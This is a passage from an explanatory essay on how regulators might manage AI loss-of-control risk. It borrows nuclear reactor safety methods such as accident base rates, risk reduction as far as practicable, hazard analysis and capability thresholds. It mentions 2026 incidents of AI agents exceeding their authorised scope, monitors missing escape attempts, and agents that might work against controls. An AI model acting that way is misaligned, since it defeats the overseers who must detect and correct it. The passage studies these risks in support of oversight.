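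The few real accidents provide a second check. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of core damage cases is about 1.5. There were five, counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. If reactors failed independently, the chance of five or more would be about 2%. If the Fukushima reactors count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is about 18%. The record therefore casts doubt on the estimate for individual reactors without clearly refuting it, and the strength of that doubt depends on whether failures with a shared cause are counted separately.

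The NRC also expects plants to report the uncertainty in their estimates. A developer that published a range for its loss-of-control estimate should account for correlated errors as well as independent ones when calculating it.

Incidents in which AI agents exceed their authorised scope could become precursor data, but the 2026 cases supply only part of what a regulator would need. They show which safeguards failed, how long people took to notice and whether they regained control. Calculating a rate also requires the amount of use, which developers know but rarely publish. The L.A. Times reports a sharp rise in such incidents in 2026, but more use or more disclosure could explain some of it. According to the Breakthrough Journal, every prominent case came from models in training or in tests designed to push their limits, so the rate may not apply to ordinary products. The cases may still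 be evidence about loss of control, which could begin inside a developer. The largest gap is the chance that such an incident would have become irrecoverable. Engineers calculate the equivalent chance for a reactor from a detailed model of the pumps, valves and power supplies that still work, but no comparable model exists for AI. The count also omits undetected incidents, which may be the most dangerous.

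### Managing the risk without proving a number

A regulator could drop the limit and require developers to reduce risk as far as practicable, as British operators must. Developers could then show that a safeguard reduces risk without knowing the total. For example, halving the rate at which a monitor misses escape attempts halves the risk from missed attempts. But deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost still takes an estimate of the total risk. At $10 million per life, halving a 1% annual risk of extinction is worth $17 trillion a year to the United States, while halving a risk of 1 in a billion is worth $1.7 million. The regulator could avoid this calculation by requiring every developer to adopt any safeguard that has worked elsewhere at a bearable cost, but it still wouldn't know whether the best available safeguards were good enough.

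Another option is to look for hazards without estimating probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and bow-ties partly because these assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. They used three methods from other industries on an imaginary developer whose staff use an AI coding agent:

- **Reading the published rules** as a description of who controls what, to find duties that nobody holds. Among about 50 gaps, they found that public documents name someone who may expand a model's deployment but nobody who may cut it back.
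- **Mapping each controller and what it controls**, then asking how each action could be unsafe. An order to stop an agent, for example, is useless if it arrives after the damage.
- **Following ordinary work** to see how small, reasonable changes add up. Reviewers may have more code to check each month, while exceptions to the rules accumulate and nobody updates the monitoring for a new model.

In all three cases the danger comes from how people and systems interact, which a test of the model alone would miss. Different analysts using these methods would produce different lists of hazards, and the third method assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, which is a serious weakness if the agent might be. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents and did not rank the hazards, because they had no data on how often each occurs or how much harm it does. A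 developer could therefore fix every hazard on the list and still not know whether the remaining risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

A third option is to use the limit only to set capability thresholds and the safeguard standards that go with them, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. Day to day, the developer then has to show only that its model is below the threshold or that its safeguards meet the standard, and tests can provide evidence for both.

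The uncertainty remains in the choice of threshold. If the developer underestimates by a factor of 1,000 how often a model at the threshold would try to escape, its models could pass every test and still exceed the limit a thousandfold. But the estimate would be public, and people could revise it. For example, an incident involving a model well below the threshold would be a reason to lower the threshold for every developer.
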